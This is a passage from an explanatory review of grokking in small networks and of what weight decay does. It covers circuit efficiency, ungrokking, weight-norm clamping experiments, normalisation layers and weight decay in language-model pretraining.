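Varma and colleagues tested four predictions using one-layer transformers, mainly on addition modulo 113. They first checked whether the two kinds of circuit differ in efficiency as predicted. They trained networks on random labels to get ones that only memorise. For networks that only use the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the runs in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric formula. They then varied the dataset size, random seed and weight decay. For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while that of the rule-based networks did not.

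Individual seeds varied a lot around these averages, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some rule-based ones. Random labels probably also make memorising look less efficient than it is for real sums, since a network can store 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one answer when the labels are genuine.

The second and third predictions concern a reversal of grokking. If networks favour the general rule only because the dataset is large, then shrinking the dataset should make them memorise again. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, and then continued training on a small subset of those pairs, which the networks already answered correctly. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

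As predicted, accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, which was also predicted, because the strength cancels out of the comparison between circuits. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the threshold did not depend on the strength of decay. These results are the best evidence for the circuit efficiency account, because if the general rule were merely harder to learn, a network that had already learned it should not lose it.

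The fourth prediction was less definite. Near the critical dataset size, either one circuit should dominate at the end of training or the two should remain mixed. A mixture would make test accuracy rise late but only to a middling level, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs showed semi-grokking, including one that finished at 83% test accuracy.

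Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. In one, trained on 1,532 examples, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule, and guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully with more training. If so, semi-grokking is often a long stage before full generalisation rather than a lasting balance between the rule and memorisation.

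The account has held up well enough that Barez and colleagues cite competition between circuits of different efficiency as an explanation of grokking. They note that this account predicted both phenomena before anyone had observed them.

### How firm is the threshold?

The critical size can vary for the same task. In one semi-grokking run, a network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70% test accuracy. Networks that started with the rule still had 70% after ungrokking on only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. One possible reason comes from the toy model, where a pure memoriser and a pure rule can both be stable when k is above 2, and a network tends to keep the one it has.

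Other experiments also found that stronger decay lets networks generalise from less data, which seems to contradict the third prediction. On addition modulo 53, with about 840 training pairs, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised at their usual weight decay of 1 but did at 5. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that networks needed a smaller share of the table when decay was stronger. In Ootani's *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which uses a transformer with about 12,000 weights, raising the decay increased the share of runs that generalised from 20% to 90%, but raising it further reduced the share to zero.

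These experiments trained networks from scratch for a limited time, whereas the ungrokking experiments started with networks that had already learned the rule. Stronger decay could speed up the switch to the rule without moving the point where the circuits are equally efficient. This would reconcile the findings, but in practice the strength of decay would still affect whether a network generalises.

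A sharp threshold does not by itself confirm the efficiency account. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that for addition modulo M, on the order of M log M of the M² pairs are enough for the generalising features to remain optimal solutions. The proof concerns whether the data support those features, not whether memorising would need a larger weight norm. It implies that the share of pairs needed shrinks as M grows, and Nanda and colleagues' runs fit this: with 20% of the pairs, their networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs at modulus 113 but generalised at once at modulus 401.

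The timing of the switch also depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the network. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) trains small networks without attention on modular arithmetic. Doubling the data cuts the time to the switch by a factor of about four, while doubling the width cuts it by a factor of only about 1.2. The efficiency account would predict a strong effect of data, since the memoriser needs larger weights for every extra example.

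### A small subnetwork takes over

Merrill and colleagues saw one circuit replace another on a different task, sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples, using SGD with weight decay. At intervals they removed the neurons with the smallest input weights, one after another, as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The remaining neurons formed the active subnetwork.

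This subnetwork was large while the networks were memorising. It shrank by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped, ending with 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. These neurons had been almost inactive during memorisation. Their norm began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while the norms of most other neurons decayed towards zero. So the network's total norm can fall while the norm of the part that computes the rule grows rapidly.

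A network can compute the product of three inputs with eight neurons, one for each possible combination of signs, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six. Because the final subnetworks have matching neuron counts, they infer that the trained networks use something similar, but they did not confirm this by analysing the weights. A four-neuron solution exists, but none of the five runs found it, so weight decay led to a compact circuit but not the one with the fewest neurons. This is unsurprising because the penalty depends on the norm of the weights rather than the number of neurons, and training may in any case miss the lowest-norm solution.

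### Wrong labels and coexisting circuits

In the experiments so far, the memoriser was redundant once the network had learned the rule. Doshi and colleagues made it necessary by giving some training examples wrong labels, which no rule can predict. In their main example, a network with 500 hidden neurons trained on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with random labels on 35% of the training pairs. Without explicit regularisation, the network had both circuits at once, so it fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly 100% on correctly labelled test pairs.

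Doshi and colleagues told the circuits apart by examining individual neurons. A neuron that helps compute the trigonometric rule has weights that rise and fall like a wave of one frequency as the input number increases. They scored every neuron on how strongly a single frequency dominates its weights, and the scores fell into two groups. When they removed the least wave-like neurons first, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples fell while test accuracy stayed high. When they removed the most wave-like neurons first, test accuracy fell and the network still reproduced the wrong labels. This shows directly that the two circuits can occupy largely separate neurons, which the toy model assumes when it adds up their squared norms.

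With weight decay, the memorising neurons gave way to generalising ones. At a decay of 5, the network memorised only some of the wrong labels. At 15, it memorised almost none, and its training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of examples with correct labels. For the other 35%, it gave the true sums. The network first fitted all the labels and generalised, and only later unlearned the wrong ones. The required decay was very strong. A setting of 15 removes 15% of every weight at each step, compared with 0.1% in Nanda and colleagues' main run. At 20, the network first generalised and then lost everything it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero.

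The strength of weight decay affects whether memorisation survives when some training labels are wrong. If all the labels are clean, the memorising circuit and the general rule give the same training outputs, so any amount of decay favours the one with the smaller parameter norm. Wrong labels change this because the memorising circuit can fit them and so reach a lower training loss than the rule. Decay then removes the memorising circuit only if the penalty on its norm exceeds this reduction in loss. We should therefore expect moderate decay to leave some memorisation in place on real data with errors and genuine exceptions.

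Other methods can also suppress a memoriser. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect in the same small network. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their outputs. In the transformers and deeper networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, only weight decay made the networks ignore the wrong labels completely.

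### Where the account may not apply

The account requires two well-separated clusters of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. Varma and colleagues think this separation is why test accuracy jumps on arithmetic tasks. They expect the many circuits a language model needs, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Efficiency is also harder to define in language models, because no single circuit gets all the training answers right. They suggest that efficiency may still help explain why weight decay preserves a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

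Parameter norm is only one constraint on training. Circuits also compete for limited space in a network's activations and can interfere with one another, and the toy model includes neither effect. It is also unclear how often the competition takes this form outside small tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that demonstrations of grokking typically use small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to observe it in its standard form in realistic settings have so far failed.

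Varma and colleagues consider the dependence on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that implicit regularisation then favours the same circuits, and that its effect adds to that of weight decay when both are present. Some later results are hard to explain by comparing norms. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks to imitate one that had already grokked a related task. The new networks generalised from only 20% of the table, without weight decay and while their norm was growing. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks that had generalised stopped doing so after very long training without weight decay, although their training set had not shrunk.

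## Whether the size of the weights is the cause

In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the parameter norm fell fastest around the time test accuracy jumped. The circuit efficiency account offers one explanation, but the falling norm could also be a side effect of the switch to the general rule. The claim that the norm drives the switch can mean that the norm has to fall, that its size determines how long the switch takes, or that it determines which circuit the network ends up with. Experiments show that the norm does not have to fall, and that its size strongly affects the timing in some networks. It is harder to test whether the norm determines which circuit the network ends up with, and the answer seems to depend on which norm we mean.

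### Fitting first, shrinking later

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the best theoretical case for the norm as the cause, using a model that learns addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts at weights (−1, 1). The gradient of the loss changes both weights equally, so within about 10 steps training reaches roughly (0, 2). These weights fit the example, but they give 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the example equally well, so the loss has no effect on the difference w₂ − w₁. Weight decay shrinks this difference from 2 towards 0, and after a few hundred steps the weights are close to (1, 1), which adds any two numbers.

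In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that a broad class of models goes through the same two phases when weight decay is very weak. Training first reaches the set of solutions that fit the data, almost as if there were no decay. The loss gradient then cancels the part of weight decay's pull that points away from this set, since moving that way would raise the loss. Nothing opposes the part along the set, so the weights slide along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. This takes a time of about 1/λ, because the pull is proportional to the decay strength λ. According to Boursier and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had already proved that training can move from a quick fit to a solution with a smaller norm, but only for certain architectures with very large initial weights.

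These proofs concern optimisation, and do not imply that test accuracy improves during the slow phase. It improves only if the solutions of smaller norm also generalise better. In one experiment where they did, Boursier and colleagues trained a product of two matrices to fill in a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 from half of its entries. The product soon fitted the known entries, but with too many channels. Much later, all but three of the channels decayed to zero and the product matched the whole table.

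Musat found the same for addition modulo 37, using a simulation in which the network fits all the training pairs exactly at every step. The output layer always has the smallest weights that achieve this fit. Only the first layer learns, by moving in the direction that most reduces the combined norm of both layers. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps but was perfect by about step 2,000, and the first layer had arranged the numbers on circles, as the trigonometric rule requires. This is strong evidence that, in this network, reducing the norm while keeping a perfect fit is enough to produce the rule.

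However, neither proof covers the most common way of training a classifier. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, the weights grow without limit once the network classifies every training example correctly. They therefore never reach a set of perfect fits that they could move along.

### Generalising while the norm rises

Several experiments have produced late generalisation without a falling norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Golechha (2024) observed grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews, even without weight decay and while the norm was rising. Golechha concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues (2024) obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and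 no weight decay. Their explanation is that the network first fits the data with roughly its initial features, and generalises only once it has learned features that suit the task.

Boursier and colleagues accept that classifiers can grok without weight decay, but say that, as far as they know, grokking in regression requires it. Kumar and colleagues' work on polynomial regression looks like an exception.

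The weight norm also grew in the networks that Singh and colleagues trained, but these networks are weaker evidence because they learned from the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked. They did not have to find the rule from the right answers alone. When networks were trained on 30% of the table without the teacher, one trained with AdamW grokked, but one trained with Adam and no weight decay had not grokked after 15,000 steps.

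A rising norm is also compatible with the efficiency account, which compares circuits that produce equally large logits. In the toy model of the previous section, the rule needs a norm of 1 and the memoriser a norm of 2 to produce logits of strength 1. With three layers, a circuit's norm grows as the cube root of its strength. If a network replaces the memoriser with the rule while its logits grow tenfold, its norm rises from 2 to about 2.15, even though the rule is the more efficient circuit. Without weight decay, cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits. These experiments therefore show that the total norm need not fall, but they do not rule out a shift towards circuits that get larger logits from the same norm.

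### Penalties other than L2

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) asked whether the L2 norm has a special role in grokking. They trained a small network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, with a penalty on the L1 norm, the L2 norm or the nuclear norm, which favours low rank. The network grokked with each penalty. With the L1 penalty, it generalised even though its L2 norm rose after memorisation.

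The delay followed the same pattern in each case. If η is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty, each step moves the weights by ηβ times the slope of the penalty. Covering a given distance among the solutions that fit therefore takes a number of steps proportional to

1/(ηβ).

Notsawo and colleagues proved this for a wide range of penalties, provided β is small and the loss is steep enough around the starting weights for training to find a good fit nearby. So halving either the learning rate or β should double the delay. The theorem gives the time training takes to get close to the smallest penalty a perfect fit can have. This is also the grokking time if the solution with that penalty generalises, which depends on the task.

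### Holding the norm fixed

The experiments so far change or remove the penalty, which also changes much else about training. Truong and colleagues instead controlled the norm of the weights. They trained a two-layer network without attention on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59, using AdamW. When they left the norm alone, it rose during memorisation and then fell under weight decay. Test accuracy reached 90% when the norm was about 54.6. This value varied by only 1–2% when the share of training data ranged from 30% to 65%. At a stronger decay, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed it by less than 1%, though the time to generalise changed sevenfold.

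Such regularity suggests a threshold that the norm has to cross. To test this, they let networks memorise the training data and from then on multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step, chosen to keep the norm at a fixed value. They used 16 random seeds for each setting. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 90% test accuracy:

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
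|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm, so there was no threshold in this range. A few of the runs at 71.0 had not finished after 30,000 steps, but in a repeat with a longer limit every run generalised. If the experiment had stopped at 20,000 steps, a norm of 71 would have seemed to prevent generalisation at the lower learning rate.

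The delay grew exponentially with the norm between about 46 and 68. Each time the norm rose by 10% of its natural value of 54.6, the delay multiplied by about 2.1. Above that range, the delay grew more slowly. When norms were measured relative to each task's natural norm, nearly the same exponent fitted four moduli from 41 to 71. A norm can also be too small. At modulus 31, networks held 15% below their natural norm memorised the data but did not generalise within the time limit.

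Two controls support the conclusion that the norm itself causes the delay. Holding the norm at its natural value caused almost no delay, so the repeated rescaling does not explain the effect. Rescaling the weights only once changed the delay by a factor of at most about 1.2, because the optimiser soon reversed the change in norm.

Truong and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that no setting of weight decay can reach the slow, high-norm states. If so, the effect of the norm could be separated from that of weak regularisation. But their comparison covered only decay strengths of 1 and above, and at a strength of 0.3 their own freely trained networks generalised at a norm of about 63.

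The exponential delay also helps explain an earlier result by some of the same researchers. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) froze the norm of three networks right after memorisation and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six generalised, while all three untouched networks did. The frozen norm was probably around 109, more than twice the value of about 48 at which the untouched networks generalised. At that norm, the delay could easily exceed the length of the experiment.

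That paper also gives a formula for the delay when the norm is free to fall. Let V be the squared norm. If the gradient of the loss is small, weight decay multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, so the time it takes to fall from V_mem, its value at memorisation, to V*, its value at generalisation, is about

log(V_mem/V*) / (2ηλ).

Under AdamW, V fell about four times more slowly than this. With that correction, the norm takes about 3,100 steps to fall from 109 to 50 at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. With constants from a single setting, the formula predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 18%, even though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

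A smaller norm is not enough for a network to generalise, however. In a network without biases, scaling all the weights down together shrinks the logits but changes none of the answers, so the direction of the weight vector has to change too. In the networks that generalised, it had turned by about 47° since memorisation when test accuracy jumped, compared with only about 12° in the six that did not generalise.

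### Networks with normalisation layers

The size of the weights can set the timing of generalisation only if it affects what the network computes. Normalisation layers such as LayerNorm remove most of the effect of weight size on the computation. Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation varied by about 15% with the amount of training data. Only the norm of the last matrix, which turns the normalised activations into logits, stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm, even this last matrix, at most roughly doubled the delay before generalisation.

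Without LayerNorm, the delay was even more sensitive to the norm than in the network without attention. Raising the held norm from 31.4 to 42.4 increased the median delay from 718 to 73,966 steps. Large language models use normalisation layers throughout, so we should not expect their total norm to control when they generalise.

The effect may also depend on the task. On sparse parity, the weight norm at which networks generalised varied with the amount of data, and holding the norm high had only the same effect as weaker weight decay. Truong and colleagues suspect that parity has many general solutions with different norms, whereas modular addition has essentially one.

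### Learning rates and rounding errors

Larger weights also lower the effective learning rate. According to Truong and colleagues, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that this rate drives the transition, rather than the weight norm on its own. They showed that deliberately raising the rate speeds up the learning of new features.

Adam's step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so raising the clamped weight norm from 46.4 to 71.0 lowers the effective learning rate by only about a third. Yet at a learning rate of 0.001, the larger norm made the delay 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. The effective learning rate can therefore account for only a small part of the norm's effect in this network.

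It is still unclear why the delay grows exponentially. One possibility is that larger weights give larger logits, and the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows. But Adam's rescaling of gradients should cancel much of this shrinkage. Truong and colleagues leave the derivation to future work.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors, and Singh and colleagues adopt this explanation. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit exceeds the others by about 20, its computed probability can therefore round to 1. The loss on that example is then exactly zero, and much of its gradient disappears. Weight decay delays this rounding by keeping the logits smaller.

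One remedy for rounding errors is StableMax, which converts logits to probabilities as softmax does but replaces the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. Singh and colleagues' networks grokked after about 6,000 steps with StableMax, compared with about 10,000 in earlier work. However, the network trained with Adam and no weight decay failed to generalise even though it also used StableMax. Preventing rounding errors is therefore unlikely to be the only way weight decay helps, although 15,000 steps may have been too few to be sure.

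### Equal norm, different connections

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested whether a network generalises quickly because its weights have a small norm or because it has the right connections. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained it again. The resulting subnetwork, known as a lottery ticket, generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

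A subnetwork has fewer weights, so it also starts with a smaller norm. To separate these factors, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the initial weights of full networks until their L1 or L2 norm matched the subnetwork's. These networks still generalised much later than the subnetwork. Sparsity alone did not help either. When they chose which weights to remove before training, either at random or by one of three standard methods, the networks did worse than the full one.

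This shows that a small initial norm doesn't explain the subnetwork's speed. The evidence against an effect of the norm during training is weaker, because the norms matched only at the start. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, too, networks that started with a low norm soon drifted back to a higher one and generalised at the usual time. The subnetwork's connections also came from a network that had already learned the rule, an advantage that no choice of norm could provide.

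In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started with networks that had memorised the training data. They used only that data to learn which weights to remove, and left the values of the other weights unchanged. Test accuracy rose to 92% after 2,000 epochs, while ordinary training with weight decay reached 95% after 1,000. Removing weights lowers the total norm, so the norm was not constant here. But the result suggests that a memorising network already contains most of the rule, and can use it without shrinking or retraining the weights involved.

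### Which circuit wins

In the clamping experiment, the rescaling after each step cancels the effect of weight decay, because weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor. The clamped networks must therefore have reached the rule through the gradient of the loss. At a fixed norm, the loss can still fall if the network moves weight from the memoriser to a circuit that produces larger logits for the same norm. The efficiency account relies on this comparison, so it could still be right even though the norm doesn't have to fall. The experiment doesn't confirm it, however, because every clamped network that finished ended up generalising. Testing what selects the circuit requires a case in which different norms favour different solutions.

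In sparse regression, whether a model generalises can depend on which norm is penalised. In the toy example from the background section, an L2 penalty leads to weights (1, 2) and an L1 penalty to (0, 2.5). If the true rule uses only the second input, only the L1 solution generalises. Notsawo and colleagues studied larger problems of this kind, in which the target depends on a few of many inputs. With an L1 penalty, the model fitted the training data first and learned the target later. With an L2 penalty alone, the test error also changed abruptly, but the model did not generalise, whatever the size of its initial weights. In modular addition, all three penalties led to generalisation, presumably because the trigonometric rule is compact by each of these measures.

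Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, made this dependence precise for linear regression with more features than examples. They measured the ratio of the fall in test error to the fall in training error just before the fit becomes perfect. When this ratio is large, two solutions with almost the same training error can generalise very differently, as in grokking. For penalties between L1 and L2, if the target depends on few enough features, the ratio grows as the penalty gets closer to L1 and as the number of those features falls. With an L1 penalty and noiseless data, the ratio becomes infinite at a critical number of examples. With an L2 penalty and noiseless data, it is zero. On noisy data, a perfect fit generalises worse than a slightly imperfect one under either penalty.

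Kur and colleagues also constructed a family of norms that differ in a single setting. On the same sparse, noiseless data, changing that setting can move the smallest-norm solution from recovering the target exactly to predicting no better than zero everywhere, while the training error stays at zero. So choosing the perfect fit with the smallest norm doesn't guarantee generalisation unless the norm suits the target.

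This seems to conflict with the proof by Xu and colleagues (2026) that grokking can occur in linear regression with an L2 penalty. As Kur and colleagues explain, the delay in that case has a different source. Part of the initial weights has no effect on predictions for the training examples, and weight decay removes it only slowly. The difference w₂ − w₁ in Musat's example is one such part. Late generalisation under weight decay can therefore come from the slow removal of this part of the initial weights, without any competition between circuits.

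In networks with several layers, weights multiply together, so an L2 penalty on them favours few neurons and low rank. The result for L2 in linear regression therefore does not carry over directly. Kur and colleagues also trained transformers on modular arithmetic and varied the scale of their outputs. Smaller scales, which they associate with a stronger preference for sparse solutions, gave larger late gains in generalisation. To apply the theory to transformers, they would first need to know in which representation the rule is sparse. For modular addition, frequencies are an obvious candidate, since Nanda and colleagues' main network used only five of the 56 available.

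## What weight decay does in large models

Most grokking experiments used small networks that saw a few thousand examples thousands of times. A large language model has billions of weights, usually sees most of its training text only once, and contains normalisation layers throughout. Under these conditions, much of the effect of weight decay comes from altering how fast the weight vectors change direction, and less comes from keeping the weights small. When text is scarce and the model is trained on it repeatedly, weight decay also becomes important for preventing overfitting.

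### Scale invariance and the effective learning rate

Weights w that feed into a normalisation layer are scale-invariant, meaning that the loss L(cw) equals L(w) for any positive number c. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by changing their direction.

Suppose we halve the weights. A given movement now turns them twice as far, so the loss is twice as steep, and the gradient doubles. Under plain gradient descent, each step is therefore twice as long, and it acts on a weight vector half as long, so the weights turn four times as far. The turn per step is proportional to

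η/‖w‖²,

which is called the effective learning rate. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its steps keep the same length when the weights shrink. Its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖, and halving the weights only doubles the turn.

Moving along w itself doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, a step at right angles makes the weights longer. Without weight decay, the norm therefore keeps growing and the weights turn more and more slowly. Weight decay counteracts this growth. If each Adam step has length ηs, it adds η²s² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two cancel when

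‖w‖² = ηs²/(2λ),

and each step then turns the weights by ηs/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ) radians. With a learning rate of 0.001, this is about 0.8 degrees at a decay of 0.1 and 2.6 degrees at a decay of 1. The calculation ignores Adam's averaging of gradients over several steps, which changes the angle but not the basic balance.

*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes this state as a rotational equilibrium, in which weight decay affects only the angle between successive weight vectors. Fixing the norm produces the same steady rotation from the start, whereas weight decay takes time to reach it. The balance also shifts when the learning rate falls, as it usually does late in training. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), Defazio (2025) found that gradients then grow relative to the weights, and proposed lowering λ in proportion to η. In the formula above, this keeps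 the norm constant.

In a fully scale-invariant network, weight decay could affect which circuit the network learns only by changing the size of the training steps. Transformers are only partly scale-invariant, so the penalty itself can still matter, for example by lowering the rank of attention matrices.

### Equal norms, unequal test errors

D'Angelo and colleagues go further and argue that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", even in networks that are not scale-invariant. In their conclusion, they soften this to "seldom valuable". They think weight decay helps by changing the course of training, not by making the final norm small.

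Their first evidence comes from image classifiers trained for many passes over the data. They trained the same network with large and small learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run after 250 epochs. Runs with the same weight decay ended with the same training loss and L2 norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but those that had started with a large learning rate had the lowest test error.

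D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay stops the network from continually lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights, so the loss stays above zero and each batch keeps pushing the weights in a slightly different direction. They conjecture that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Their experiments support this explanation. Sensitivity fell steadily as the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient λ rose, and different combinations with the same product gave similar test errors. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the error was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005. At higher values, the networks became less sensitive but generalised worse.

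This is good evidence that the final norm does not determine how well a network generalises. It is weaker evidence against the circuit efficiency account, which compares the norms of competing circuits inside one network. Two networks with the same total norm could divide it differently between memorising and generalising circuits, and D'Angelo and colleagues did not look for circuits.

### One pass over the text

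When a language model sees each piece of text only once, it has little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 50,000 steps on web text. Even without weight decay, training loss and validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) were nearly equal. Yet decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained the language model Chinchilla, had seen a similar reduction in loss of about 0.02, which appeared only after about 80% of training.

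D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this gain to the effective learning rate. Weight decay keeps the norm of the weights smaller, so each update turns them further. Early in training, these larger turns amplify gradient noise and raise the loss. But they also move the model away from its random starting point more quickly, so the loss ends up lower once the learning rate falls and the noise fades.

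To test this, they trained a model without weight decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖ matched a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout training, so the gain didn't require a penalty on the weights, at least in this small model. The match held only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of a number's fraction instead of 23, the model without decay diverged. In a separate bfloat16 experiment with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged, while training with decay remained stable.

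Weight decay does not always help larger models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a billion weights did not benefit from weight decay in one pass over 96 billion tokens, and converged faster without it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that, in single-pass training, a decay strength of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. If weight decay acts mainly through the effective learning rate, its benefit depends on how well the original learning rate suited the model, so it is unsurprising that results differ.

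### Training repeatedly on scarce text

The case for weight decay as a regulariser is much stronger when models train on the same text repeatedly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train the best possible model on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of web text and models with up to 1.4 billion weights. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, models overfit when they had too many weights or trained for too many epochs. Even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned, the 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than one with 600 million.

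They then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings, changing one at a time until no change improved the model. The best decay was 8 to 32 times the usual value:

| Weights | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The best validation loss with the usual decay was 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss with tuned decay would approach 3.43 as models grew, and that the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match this. They extrapolated from four model sizes, but even to match the 1.4-billion-weight model they trained, the usual recipe would need 2.09 times as much text.

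The usual decay may be too slow for such short runs. The largest model trained for about 6,100 steps. At its peak learning rate, a decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% of each weight per step, so a weight that received no gradient would take about 6,900 steps to halve. With a decay of 3.2, it would take about 220. The best decay rose with model size, fell with the number of tokens, and stayed near 0.8 when the two grew in proportion.

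Other experiments with repeated text support the same conclusion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* finds that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut its fitted measure of overfitting by about 70%. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that standard next-token language models improved steadily as decay rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and that a decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting.

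Strong decay also largely removes the advantage that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, show over standard models under weak decay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. At a decay of 0.1, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the standard model 3.88. With strong decay, the two had comparable losses at all three sizes tested. Random masking itself seems to act as a regulariser, since the diffusion models coped with repeated data even under weak decay.

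These results resemble the experiments with wrong labels more than the ones with clean arithmetic, because no rule can predict every next word of a text. A model that has read a sentence 16 times can lower its training loss by memorising it, so we should expect only strong weight decay to suppress this.

But lower validation loss alone doesn't show that weight decay replaced memorising circuits with generalising ones. Weight decay could also have lowered the loss through the noise that D'Angelo and colleagues describe. The usual recipe also had a tuned learning rate, so changing the peak learning rate could not have produced the same improvement. However, Kim and colleagues did not match the effective learning rate throughout training, so their experiment cannot separate the direct effect of the penalty from its effect on how far each update turns the weights.

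The best strength of weight decay also depends on what happens to the model afterwards. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models lowered the estimated best loss further, to 3.17. The average was better when each model was trained with about half the decay and twice as many epochs, even though each model then overfitted more on its own. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing language model on mathematical text, weight decay did not help. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found that weight decay had only a minimal and noisy effect in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task.

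### Weight decay and later learning

Weight decay during the original training can affect how well a model learns later, an ability Han and colleagues call plasticity. The team trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights at different strengths of decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, common sense and safety.

On the reasoning tasks, models trained on 20 tokens per weight did best after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained with a weight decay of 1.0. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the best value was 0.3. These values were usually higher than the ones that gave the lowest pretraining loss, and never lower. In the 140-token case, raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 worsened the pretraining validation loss from 2.61 to 2.71, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Strong decay still helped when Han and colleagues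 varied the learning rate in both phases.

Because they set the strength of decay themselves, we can attribute several differences between the models to it:

- Fine-tuned models performed better, up to a point.
- The query-key product in attention had lower rank.
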